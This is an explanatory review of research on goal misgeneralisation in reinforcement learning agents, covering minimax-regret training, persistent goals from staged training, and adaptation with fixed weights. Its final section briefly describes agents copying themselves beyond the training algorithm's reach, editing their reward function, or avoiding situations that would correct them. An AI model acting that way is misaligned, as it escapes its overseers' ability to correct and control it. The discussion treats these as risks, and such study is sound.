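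Suppose training gets within 1% of the best score and one level in 200 is distinguishing. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, a policy that looks nearly perfect in training can lose over half of the possible reward. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. It doesn't account for inductive biases, so it doesn't show whether training will find this policy or a better one.

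The second theorem concerns a different way of training. Instead of the average return, the agent's training minimises its regret on the worst possible mix of levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels and $G$ is the policy's expected regret on it. One can picture an adversary that looks at each policy and picks the levels where it misses the most reward. If a mouse in a maze runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could play every level perfectly. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix, including the one it meets in use.

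The adversary needs to look for high regret, because one that looked for the lowest reward would pick levels that no policy can solve. An unsolvable level has no regret, since even the best policy earns nothing there. When the researchers tried using low reward instead, the cheese was walled off from the mouse in about 80% of the adversary's stored levels, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

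The theorem requires that the policy can see which level it is in, but the stockroom's closed bins hide this. The paper has a weaker version of the theorem for hidden levels, which the robot illustrates. The robot's regret is how far its score falls short of the 20 points earned by a robot that knows where the bolts are. A wrong first guess adds 2 points of regret, because the robot gets a penalty instead of a reward, but it then knows which shelf to use. If it chooses its first shelf by tossing a coin, its expected regret is 1 wherever the bolts are, and no policy can guarantee less. A robot that always goes to A has a regret of 40 when the bins are swapped, so minimax training would reject it.

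In a stockroom where the bolts are always on A, the coin-tossing robot loses an average of one point per episode, so the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + 1$. That seems worthwhile for a robot that would otherwise risk losing 40 points, but not if nobody ever touches the bins.

### What happened in the mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests, with keys scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and all the test levels were distinguishing.

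Ordinary training on a fixed mix kept producing mice with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner maze and the maze with keys, but 1% was enough in the dish maze. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these figures suggest there is no general answer to how much variation an agent needs. Training for longer helped a little. In the dish maze, with a share of 0.1%, the failure gradually disappeared as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

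Those methods approximate the adversary. The simpler one stores levels where the agent's regret seems high and trains the agent on them again. The more flexible one also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, every version prevented the failure when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best combination, the more flexible method with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three mazes at every share tested above zero.

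Regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside a toy maze, because that requires knowing the best possible return in each level. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. In the maze with keys, the flexible adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. An agent seldom earns a high return by luck in levels where chests are scarce, so its highest return stays low, and so does the estimated regret. The adversary then neglects those levels, which are the ones that would expose the wrong goal.

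The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to appear. An adversary can replay or copy only levels it already has. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it had no distinguishing levels to use when their share was zero. When edits could move the cheese freely, the method prevented the failure even at a share of zero. Some trained mice also handled particular cheese positions badly.

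A further test shows that details that look irrelevant can have a large effect. The network received the maze as a stack of grids, one marking the walls, one the mouse and so on. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese. When the researchers cut the six to one, even ordinary training produced fairly robust mice at small shares. The extra copies of the dish made ordinary training much more prone to the wrong goal, though the rewards were the same throughout. They hardly affected the regret-based methods.

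These results only partly address whether an agent notices that it has stopped being rewarded. The mice had no memory and saw the whole maze, so a mouse succeeded by going to the cheese wherever it saw it. None had to learn from its rewards that the cheese had moved. The paper gives the weaker theorem, but no experiment, for changes the agent cannot see.

### Goals left over from earlier training

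The agents discussed so far each trained on a single mix of levels. Many systems train in stages, and an agent can keep pursuing a goal from an early stage after that stage ends. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve trained in a single stage to fetch one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 also had a second stage, in which the goal was either a new object or the same one again. They then put each agent in 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded over 100 episodes which object it reached first.

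The agents chose between two objects fairly consistently, even though nothing in training had determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of that agent's comparisons. In the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. This average comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. So an agent outside its training conditions can have stable preferences that nobody chose.

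The earlier goal clearly affected these preferences. An agent that trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and things with the first object's shape. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and limited the preference for the new one. An agent that had first learned to fetch a red object of another shape could already reach the red cross by going for red, so after training on the cross it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

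Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model that resembles a classic theory of conditioning in animals. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until their sum reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 1, and all feature values start at 0 and are learned at the same rate. The agent trains first on a red ring and then on a red cross.

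| Training so far | Red | Ring | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

At the start of the second stage, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross share the remaining 0.5 equally, so the cross ends up with 0.25, half the value it would have had without the earlier stage. The ring keeps all of its value because no rings appear in the second stage. This agent would therefore prefer a red ring to a red cross (1.25 against 1), although it finished its training on crosses.

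The model therefore implies that a habit fades if the agent meets the old object during training and does worse by going for it, but not just because the habit has stopped being useful. In the full model, an unrewarded object in the maze has this effect because the update lowers the value of its features. Retraining the robot in a stockroom where shelf A is locked would leave its attraction to shelf A intact.

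The model predicts preferences fairly well from training history alone. It identifies the preferred object in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on how one treats episodes in which the agent reached neither object, while a version that uses only the last goal does so in 72% to 77%. These figures are for the data Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model also did better than the alternatives on agents held out from the fitting. A version that ignores the order of the stages does nearly as well, so the order usually matters less than which goals the training included.

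Some of the detail may be specific to these mazes. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. The finding that early goals persist is still better supported than any ranking of colours and shapes, because it rests on comparisons across many agents.

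If goals persist in the sphere-visiting setting as they do in the mazes, an agent that meets unreliable guides only after learning to follow could keep its early habit of following, which could slow down its learning of anything else. Unreliable guides would at least let the agent experience losing reward by following, which an absent guide does not.

### How far can variety go?

When researchers knew what to vary in training, a little variety usually helped a lot. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels changed the CoinRun agent's goal, and training on 100-step episodes stopped another agent from hoarding shields. But the researchers had built these failures on purpose, so they knew which feature of training to change, whereas an engineer with a new product does not.

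Shah and colleagues think the core difficulty is that every training environment has countless features that never change, and a learned goal may depend on any of them. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers, and nobody would think to test it with a pandemic. People also miss much simpler features. Shah and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

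In their own experiment, they gave a language model with 280 billion parameters ten example dialogues in which it was to ask for the unknown values in a sum such as x + y − 3 and then answer. All ten examples had exactly two unknowns, so none showed an answer given without asking a question first. The model did well with one or three unknowns, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?"

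Varying the goal's position only partly during training sometimes has a wider effect than expected, as it did when the coin moved only within the last fifth of the CoinRun levels. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within one corner region of a maze, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. There seems to be no way to tell in advance which will happen.

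An adversary that searches for high regret can shorten the list, because nobody has to specify beforehand which levels matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* argues that this approach should improve as AI does, since a more capable system would also make a more capable adversary. But the adversary can search only among levels the simulator can produce. It could move the cheese because somebody had made its position adjustable, but it could not create a pandemic in a simulator without diseases. The method also needs a correct reward in every strange level it finds, and those levels are where hand-written reward rules are most likely to be wrong.

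Another approach accepts that training leaves several goals possible and tries to account for all of them. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent record the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. A proprietary algorithm then compared these images with those from training and produced two guesses about what the reward was for: reaching the right-hand end, or getting the coin. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent that pursued the average of the two guesses got it in 65.42%. The figure rose to 71.70% when a person picked the right guess from a pair of pictures and the agent trained further on it. The method needed a sample of the new levels before it could form the right guess, so it would help with a change that has already begun, but not with one the agent meets on its own.

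Designers who can't list everything that might change an agent's payoff may still be able to train it to respond when its reward drops. A swapped bin, a reprogrammed scanner and a wrong guide have little in common except that each reduces the agent's reward. If training moves the reward around in ways the agent can't see beforehand, and the policy has a memory and receives its past rewards, the highest-scoring policies will be those that respond to a shortfall. In the example of the two robots, this raises $p$ without anyone having to foresee the particular swap. Meta-reinforcement learning does roughly this. Whether a response learned from some causes carries over to others is an empirical question. This training would not help the agent with the shields, because its rewards never fell.

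## Does competence in a new environment require noticing, and can fixed weights provide it?

An agent can do well in a new environment without learning anything from its rewards. The mice in the mazes did so because they could see the cheese before they moved.

### Two doors

Suppose a reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and an agent gets ten tries. The reward stays behind the same door throughout, and the other door gives no reward.

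In one version, a lamp hangs over the winning door. An agent that always goes to the lamp earns 10 wherever the reward is, so it never has a failure to respond to.

In the other version, the doors look identical. An agent that always opens the left door earns either 10 or 0, so it averages 5. An agent that switches after a first failure earns 10 if its first guess is right and 9 if it is wrong, so it averages 9.5. No agent can average more, because it can't tell the doors apart before the first try.

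If an agent can observe what determines the payoff before it acts, a fixed rule that responds to that observation is enough. If the payoff depends on something hidden, only feedback can reveal it, and an agent that ignores feedback will do badly however skilled it is otherwise. The coin in CoinRun and the absence of the monsters were visible, so a better rule would have prevented both failures. The contents of the closed bins and the correct order of the spheres were hidden. A reliable guide shows the agent the right choice, as the lamp does, while the anti-expert shows it a wrong one.

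The lamp also shows why the criterion is less tidy in practice. Suppose it hangs over the winning door with probability $p$. Following it every time earns $10p$ on average, while following it but switching after a failure earns

$$10p + 9(1-p) = 9 + p.$$

If the lamp was always right in training, both agents scored 10 there. When the lamp is always wrong, the agent that responds to failure scores 9 and the other scores 0. Responding to failure is therefore useful even when a clue seems to show which action will be rewarded, because the clue may be misleading or the agent may misread it.

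### Clues that the agent cannot read reliably

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) discuss misreading in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are, or peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking would have been better.

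A perfect reader of maps would find nothing hidden in this task. But the robot has seen only a few maps, so it can't be sure how to read the next one, and for its purposes the otters might as well be out of sight. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by treating the agent's uncertainty as a hidden part of the environment. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the evidence from training and $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ the plausibility of each possible environment $M$ given that evidence. At the start of an episode, chance draws one environment from this distribution and doesn't reveal which. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which they call the *epistemic POMDP*. A policy's return in it is

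$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

and if the starting assumptions about the possible environments were sound, this equals the return to expect in the test. The best policy generally depends on the history of the episode, because whatever has happened so far is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

They demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent had to assign each picture to one of ten categories. A wrong guess lost the agent 1 point and the same picture came back, for up to 20 guesses, while a right guess ended the episode. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN agent either classified a new picture correctly on its first guess or repeated the same wrong guess every time. Two variants scored just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first miss, and the other guessed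 the categories in order from most to least likely, which is the best possible strategy.

If a picture has only two plausible labels, one 90% likely and the other 10%, an agent that repeats its first choice misses 20 times in one case out of ten, or 2 times on average. Crossing off a failed label reduces the average to 0.1. For an agent without memory, which can't cross labels off, Ghosh and colleagues derive a compromise in which it chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its plausibility. Here the probabilities are 75% and 25%, and the agent misses 0.6 times on average. Choosing randomly works less well than noticing a failure, but it stops the agent from repeating one mistake forever.

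Memory matters more when mistakes bring penalties. In another of their examples, there are two equally likely environments and two risky actions. In one environment, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −2. In the other, these rewards are swapped. Doing nothing gives 0 in both. Without memory, the best policy is to do nothing, although that is not the best action in either environment. With memory and ten steps, the agent should try a risky action and switch to the other if it loses. This earns 10 if the first try is right and 7 if it is wrong, for an average of 8.5.

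LEEP, the practical method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels, discourages them from diverging, and keeps any action that at least one of them favours. On four video games with 200 training levels each, it clearly beat a standard method in three and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard method scored worse on new levels as training went on, and ended below the random policy it had started from. But the theory behind LEEP is for policies without memory, which hedge in advance by varying their actions but don't respond to a failure when it happens.

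Ghosh and colleagues therefore support the claim that competence requires noticing, but only conditionally. If one policy is best in every environment that remains plausible, the agent can follow it and ignore its history.

### What a robust agent must know

Two theorems seem to go further. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that can cope with a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, which describes what affects what and how strongly.

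The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices, roughly as in the warehouse example. Suppose the bolts are on shelf A on 80% of days and on shelf B on the rest. Somebody tells the robot that, with probability $q$, a worker has since moved everything to B. The bolts are now on A with probability $0.8(1-q)$, so a perfect robot goes to A as long as this is above one half, which means $q < 0.375$. An observer who varies $q$ and sees the robot's choice flip at 0.375 can calculate the 80%. With enough such tests on enough variables, the observer can reconstruct the whole model. If the agent is only nearly perfect, the reconstruction is approximate, and when the agent's regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it.

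In this proof, though, somebody tells the robot about the change. Richens and Everitt assume this deliberately, because coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires, the harder one requires too. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so must already understand how it affects their illnesses. This standard of competence is demanding, but it doesn't require the doctor to notice the change. The theorem shows what an agent needs to respond well once it knows of a change. It doesn't cover changes to the reward rule, such as the reprogrammed scanner, or tasks in which the agent's actions affect the reward by changing the environment.

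Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to the question. He considers two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite choices. Suppose that after one record of trips the next bolt is 80% likely to be on A, and after another it is 80% likely to be on B, while the robot's camera shows the same aisle in both cases. If the robot's memory doesn't separate the two records, it will succeed half the time on average, when 80% was possible, so it misses 37.5% of the success available. In general, if a share $q$ of the comparisons are of this kind and the right choice is at least $\gamma$ better than a coin toss, the average share missed is at least

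$$q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

For the robot, $q = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. An agent that does better than this bound must have a memory that distinguishes the two records. Nayebi concludes that if a change in conditions reverses the best choice, the memory of an agent with low enough regret must be sensitive to that change.

This result implies that competence requires noticing, at least in the sense of keeping track, but only for the mix of situations that defines competence. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type can force an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test. If $q$ is zero, as it was for the robot that trained with the bolts always on A, the bound is also zero, and the robot may ignore any number of nuts.

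Some hold that an agent that keeps opening an empty door isn't intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes this view precise by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks lie from that experience. Skill is only the output of this process, so by this definition the agent that follows the lamp has a skill but has shown no intelligence if its designers built the rule in.

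That makes responsiveness to experience part of intelligence by definition, so the definition can't serve as evidence that competence requires it. If anything, the definition separates competence from intelligence, since it allows a system to be highly skilled but hardly intelligent. It also leaves open whether to assess a trained network or the process that trained it. A network with fixed weights and no memory acquires nothing further, although its training process acquired a great deal. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles Chollet designed to test the idea may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Even an agent that learns new skills efficiently could be slow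 to give up an old one.

### How fixed weights can hold a learning procedure

If the payoff is hidden, a competent agent has to learn from feedback while it acts. Meta-reinforcement learning trains networks to do this with fixed weights. Duan and colleagues' *RL$^2$* and Wang and colleagues' *Learning to reinforcement learn* introduced its modern form in the same month of 2016. The first title is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", and the main idea is this combination of fast and slow learning.

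In the example of the two identical doors, the network receives at each try what it sees, its previous action and the reward that followed. A recurrent layer combines these with an internal state carried over from earlier tries. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the internal state persists over several episodes of the same task, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights only after those episodes, to increase their total reward. Then a new task begins, with a blank internal state and the reward behind a newly chosen door.

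Because the winning door differs from task to task, the weights can't usefully store its location. A network that always opens the left door averages 5, however long it trains. A network that happens to change doors after a failure earns more, so the algorithm strengthens whatever led from "left, no reward" to "right". Over many tasks, the weights come to hold a procedure for finding the reward, while the internal state holds what the network has learned about the current task. The weights change over thousands of tasks and stop changing when training ends, but the internal state can still change after a single try.

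No one has to program the network to explore, either. The training algorithm counts the reward from all episodes, so an early try that loses a point but reveals the winning door is worth making. This incentive can be too weak if rewards are very rare. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes one remedy, counting only the reward from later episodes so that the network isn't penalised for exploring in the early ones.

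For the simple doors, the procedure is just "stay after a reward, switch after a failure". Now make the doors unreliable, so that the better one pays on 80% of tries and the other on 20%. Write $a = 1$ for left and $-1$ for right, and $r = 1$ for a reward and $-1$ for none. The evidence for the left door is then a running total,

$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_i r_i ,$$

and by Bayes' rule the odds that left is the better door are $4^{S_t}$. The best possible policy goes left when the total is positive and right when it is negative. A recurrent network needs only to add one number to its internal state after each try, which fixed weights can do.

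Trained networks seem to approach this ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared such networks with the mathematically best agents on prediction tasks and bandit problems. The two behaved alike and had a similar computational structure, in that each could approximately simulate the other's internal states. These were small problems whose best solution the researchers could calculate, and a network in a harder setting may learn a less familiar strategy. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined a transformer trained on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments and found that its strategy matched neither standard type of reinforcement learning algorithm. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory and looked them up when it had to decide.

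### The right procedure for the wrong world

Keeping a running total is the best procedure when the doors never change. Suppose the left door gives fifteen rewards in a row and the two doors then trade places. The total starts at 15 and falls by 0.6 per try on average, so the agent needs about 25 tries to get it back to zero. Its memory and arithmetic are sound, but it treats the failures as bad luck at a door with an excellent record, which was correct in every world it trained on.

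If the doors had swapped places with probability 0.05 before each try in training, the best procedure would also have shifted the agent's belief slightly towards even odds after every update, to allow for a swap since the last try. After a long run of rewards, this agent would be 93% confident that the left door is still the better one. One failure would lower that to 75%, and a second would lower it to 44% and make the agent switch. So two agents of the same design, both excellent learners by the standards of their own training, respond differently to the same change: the first switches after about 25 tries, and the second after two failures.

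Networks can learn this second kind of procedure. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several types of network to predict sequences whose source switched at unmarked points. The networks came close to the best known algorithms and behaved as if they were inferring where the switches had occurred. They only had to predict, though, so a wrong inference could not limit the evidence they received. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, a recurrent network chose between options whose rewards drifted. It learned faster when the rewards changed faster, and did better than standard bandit methods, including UCB.

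### From new tasks to changing ones

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the best-known demonstration of learned adaptation at scale, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA). The researchers trained AdA on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, then tested it on 30 new tasks written by hand. With its weights fixed, AdA improved from one attempt to the next, about as fast as human players on most of the tasks. In 2023 this was striking evidence that an agent can learn an unfamiliar task from its own recent experience.

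However, each of those tasks stayed the same from one attempt to the next. Run and Ding point out that an agent can be good at new tasks and still fail when a task changes halfway through an episode. In a fixed task, every earlier attempt is useful evidence, so an agent trained only on fixed tasks has never had a reason to discount old evidence. They also separate announced changes from changes the agent has to infer, since success with announced changes may show only that the agent can follow an instruction. The revealing test is an unannounced change with the old evidence still in memory. They would pair it with a test in which the old conditions return, because an agent that remembers only the last few steps would pass the first test.

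Some recent experiments come close to this. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), a transformer with fixed weights moved around small maps with holes in them. After 30 episodes, the researchers changed the map's size or moved its holes, start or goal, without telling the agent. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the agent's performance dropped after the change and then recovered almost to its earlier level, apparently because the agent relied more on recent events. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports near-optimal regret for transformers on bandit problems with changing rewards, including at rates of change not seen in training.

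So networks with fixed weights can notice a change, even an unannounced one. In the bandit problems, though, the networks had trained on rewards that changed, and only the rate of change was new. Training on changes also doesn't guarantee that a model will notice them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and found that it responded weakly and unreliably to a single reversal of reward, even though some of those experiments had several.

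### When training teaches an agent to switch

An agent that trains in a world with changing payoffs may still not learn to respond when they change. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a text game simple enough to calculate the right answer at every step. A locked chest blocks the way, and the agent has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer never does. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then only the hammer works. A failure produces the same message, "nothing", whether or not the lock has changed.

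If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock after $k$ failures of the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^{k}},$$

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The hammer is the better bet once this exceeds 44%, so the agent should try the key twice and then switch.

The researchers first trained small language models on nine million games by a scripted player, who switched to the hammer with exactly these probabilities. The models copied the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for getting out of the room, then made them more decisive. They now chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. The training moved the models towards the better choice in both cases, even though most rewarded games were won with the key, which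 might have been expected to strengthen the old habit.

The result was very different when the scripted games rarely showed a timely switch. The proportion of changed locks was the same, so switching after two failures would still have earned more reward. When the games showed a switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch, provided the algorithm compared attempts in small groups. When they showed it in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, reinforcement learning reduced the models' already small tendency to switch by between a quarter and a half, because it could only reward a switch that the model tried, and meanwhile it kept rewarding the key.

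Whether a run learned to switch depended on how often switching succeeded during training. The algorithm learned from groups of attempts at the same problem, and it could learn switching from a group only if at least one attempt in it switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of such groups over the whole run was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. More training therefore helped, and at the level where every run had failed, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times as much training.

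The same limit applies to the two warehouse robots. Even if the bins are swapped in some training episodes, training can't produce the robot that switches unless the policy sometimes tries shelf B after a failure and finds the bolts.

The game had nine rules of this kind, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and most runs learned to switch on all nine or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general strategy of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. A response to lost reward can therefore carry over from some causes to others, at least when the causes are as similar as a jammed lock and a wall of ice that won't melt.

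### Changes of a kind that training left out

A network that adapts with fixed weights still follows a fixed rule. The rule takes a whole history as input, where a simpler policy takes a single observation, but training shaped it only for the histories it included. Learned adaptation can therefore fail in the same way as the habit of going to shelf A. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) argues that gradient descent, the usual method of updating weights, is a well-defined learning process that can be expected to improve on any task, whereas a learned procedure has no such guarantee outside its training.

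Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In their simplest task, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a hidden goal on the edge. Its reward at every step is minus its distance from the goal, so it can tell from the reward whether it is getting closer. They trained agents with goals in one quarter of the edge, such as the left, and tested them with goals in another.

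Each agent's score is on a scale where 0 is the performance of an untrained network and 1 is that of a network trained from scratch on the new task. Agents trained by the RL² method averaged −0.49 with their weights fixed, worse than an untrained network. These agents had a memory, received their rewards, and had practised using both to find a goal. They could presumably distinguish between goals on the left. But their training had never required them to consider the right, so their skill at learning from reward did not extend there.

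| Task outside training | RL² with fixed weights | RL² with weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in another part of the circle | −0.49 | 0.52 |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Simulated cheetah, new target speed | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Cheetah, from target speeds to running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| From cheetah to ant or the reverse | 0.00 | 0.39 |

VariBAD, a second method that adapts with fixed weights, did about as badly, scoring between −0.20 and 0.27. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that learned adaptation often works only on the exact mix of tasks used in training. To address this, they train several agents for different degrees of departure from that mix and choose among them once the new tasks arrive.

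An agent in this position may also give no sign of doubt. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that this training approximates ideal agents, which act in a new situation as if they knew how uncertain it was. They can be unsure which familiar possibility holds, but they don't behave differently when none does. The paper proposes changes to the training that make agents sensitive to this kind of ignorance, and shows that these changes work in simple decision experiments.

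Newer systems have considerably extended the range of learned adaptation. *Vintix II* (2026) reports that earlier large models of this type remained weak on unseen tasks, and that a different kind of model, trained on a wide range of control problems, did substantially better. *METTA* (2026) gives the agent a memory that keeps adapting during use. On families of simulated robot tasks left out of its training, it succeeded far more often than RL² and outperformed other methods by up to about 40%. The failures that Xiong and colleagues measured therefore partly reflect narrow training and older forms of memory, and are not a fixed limit on what such agents can do.

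*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes an even clearer case, a transformer trained only on randomly generated problems with nine states. With its weights unchanged, the transformer then learned to cross a small grid beside a cliff, although its training had included no grids. It seems to have learned a general rule for updating estimates from rewards, which would work on almost any problem of that size. But it did not have to decide when to explore. A separate program turned its estimates into actions and made 10% of them random, so it always received some evidence about the alternatives.

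The proposal to train the agent among the spheres with unreliable guides would therefore work only if leaving the guide earned reward often enough for the algorithm to reinforce it. The weights might then hold a general procedure for dealing with bad guides. That procedure would be more likely to work for a guide that turned bad halfway through, or for a fault unrelated to guides, if these closely resembled the changes the agent had practised.

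Updating the weights during use is one way around this dependence, and in Xiong and colleagues' experiments it raised RL²'s scores on every task. But an agent that updates its weights still has to explore. MAML, a method that always adapts by updating its weights, scored 0.80 when the reward showed the distance to the goal and 0.00 when there was a reward only near the goal. The agent kept searching in the direction where its training goals had been, so it never found a reward to learn from.

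## Does continued learning correct the failure?

If the engineers leave the training algorithm running after the robot starts work, the algorithm adjusts the robot's weights a little each time the robot brings back a nut from shelf A, and the old habit should weaken. Researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem, but they agree on which cases are most worrying.

### Correction comes after the action

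In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) discusses a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose maze learners appeared in the first section, for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Byrnes thinks such agents would be dangerous, but also that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning. The agents he has in mind have a learned critic that rates the plans they consider. In an unfamiliar situation, the critic may overrate a plan. When the agent carries out that plan, the reward is lower than the critic estimated, and the algorithm lowers the estimate. The situation is now familiar, so the agent should not make that mistake again.

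Byrnes allows two exceptions. Some actions can't be undone, such as copying oneself to another computer or editing the reward function, so a correction afterwards comes too late. An agent may also deliberately avoid the situations that would correct it. Many people never try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but they have learned to expect that taking it would be bad, and because they avoid it, the reward never changes that expectation. Avoiding the drug is sensible for the person, but a designer who relies on reward to shape an agent can't correct its behaviour in situations it refuses to enter.

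The second exception covers more than deliberate avoidance. The Q-learning robot in the first section never tested its estimate for shelf B, which was stuck at −1. If it could also stand still, with a value of 0, it would give up on shelf A after two penalties. Continued learning would then stop the losses, but the robot would never find the bolts on B. An agent that learns from what it does will test its overestimates by acting on them, but it can keep an underestimate indefinitely.

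Byrnes answers that powerful future agents will explore well. A chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad can still discover the queen sacrifice later, because it tries a wide range of strategies. It is reasonable to expect this of a program that can play millions of practice games at no risk, but less so of a robot that has only one stockroom to learn in.

Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data, and its next action as a test of what it learned from those data. On this view, the difference between training and use remains even when learning continues, because the agent can still meet a situation where, for the first time, the intended goal and a proxy require different actions. It will act on whichever goal it has learned, and only afterwards receive the reward that could distinguish the two.

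These positions are compatible. If the bins stay swapped for 5,000 trips, a robot with fixed weights earns 10,000 points less than it could, while a robot that switches after 100 failures loses only 200. This is the benefit Byrnes describes. But the second robot still fails 100 times before it switches, and if one of those failures brings a shelf down on somebody, the later improvement doesn't help that person. Both sides give the example of an agent that copies itself to a computer the training algorithm can't reach.

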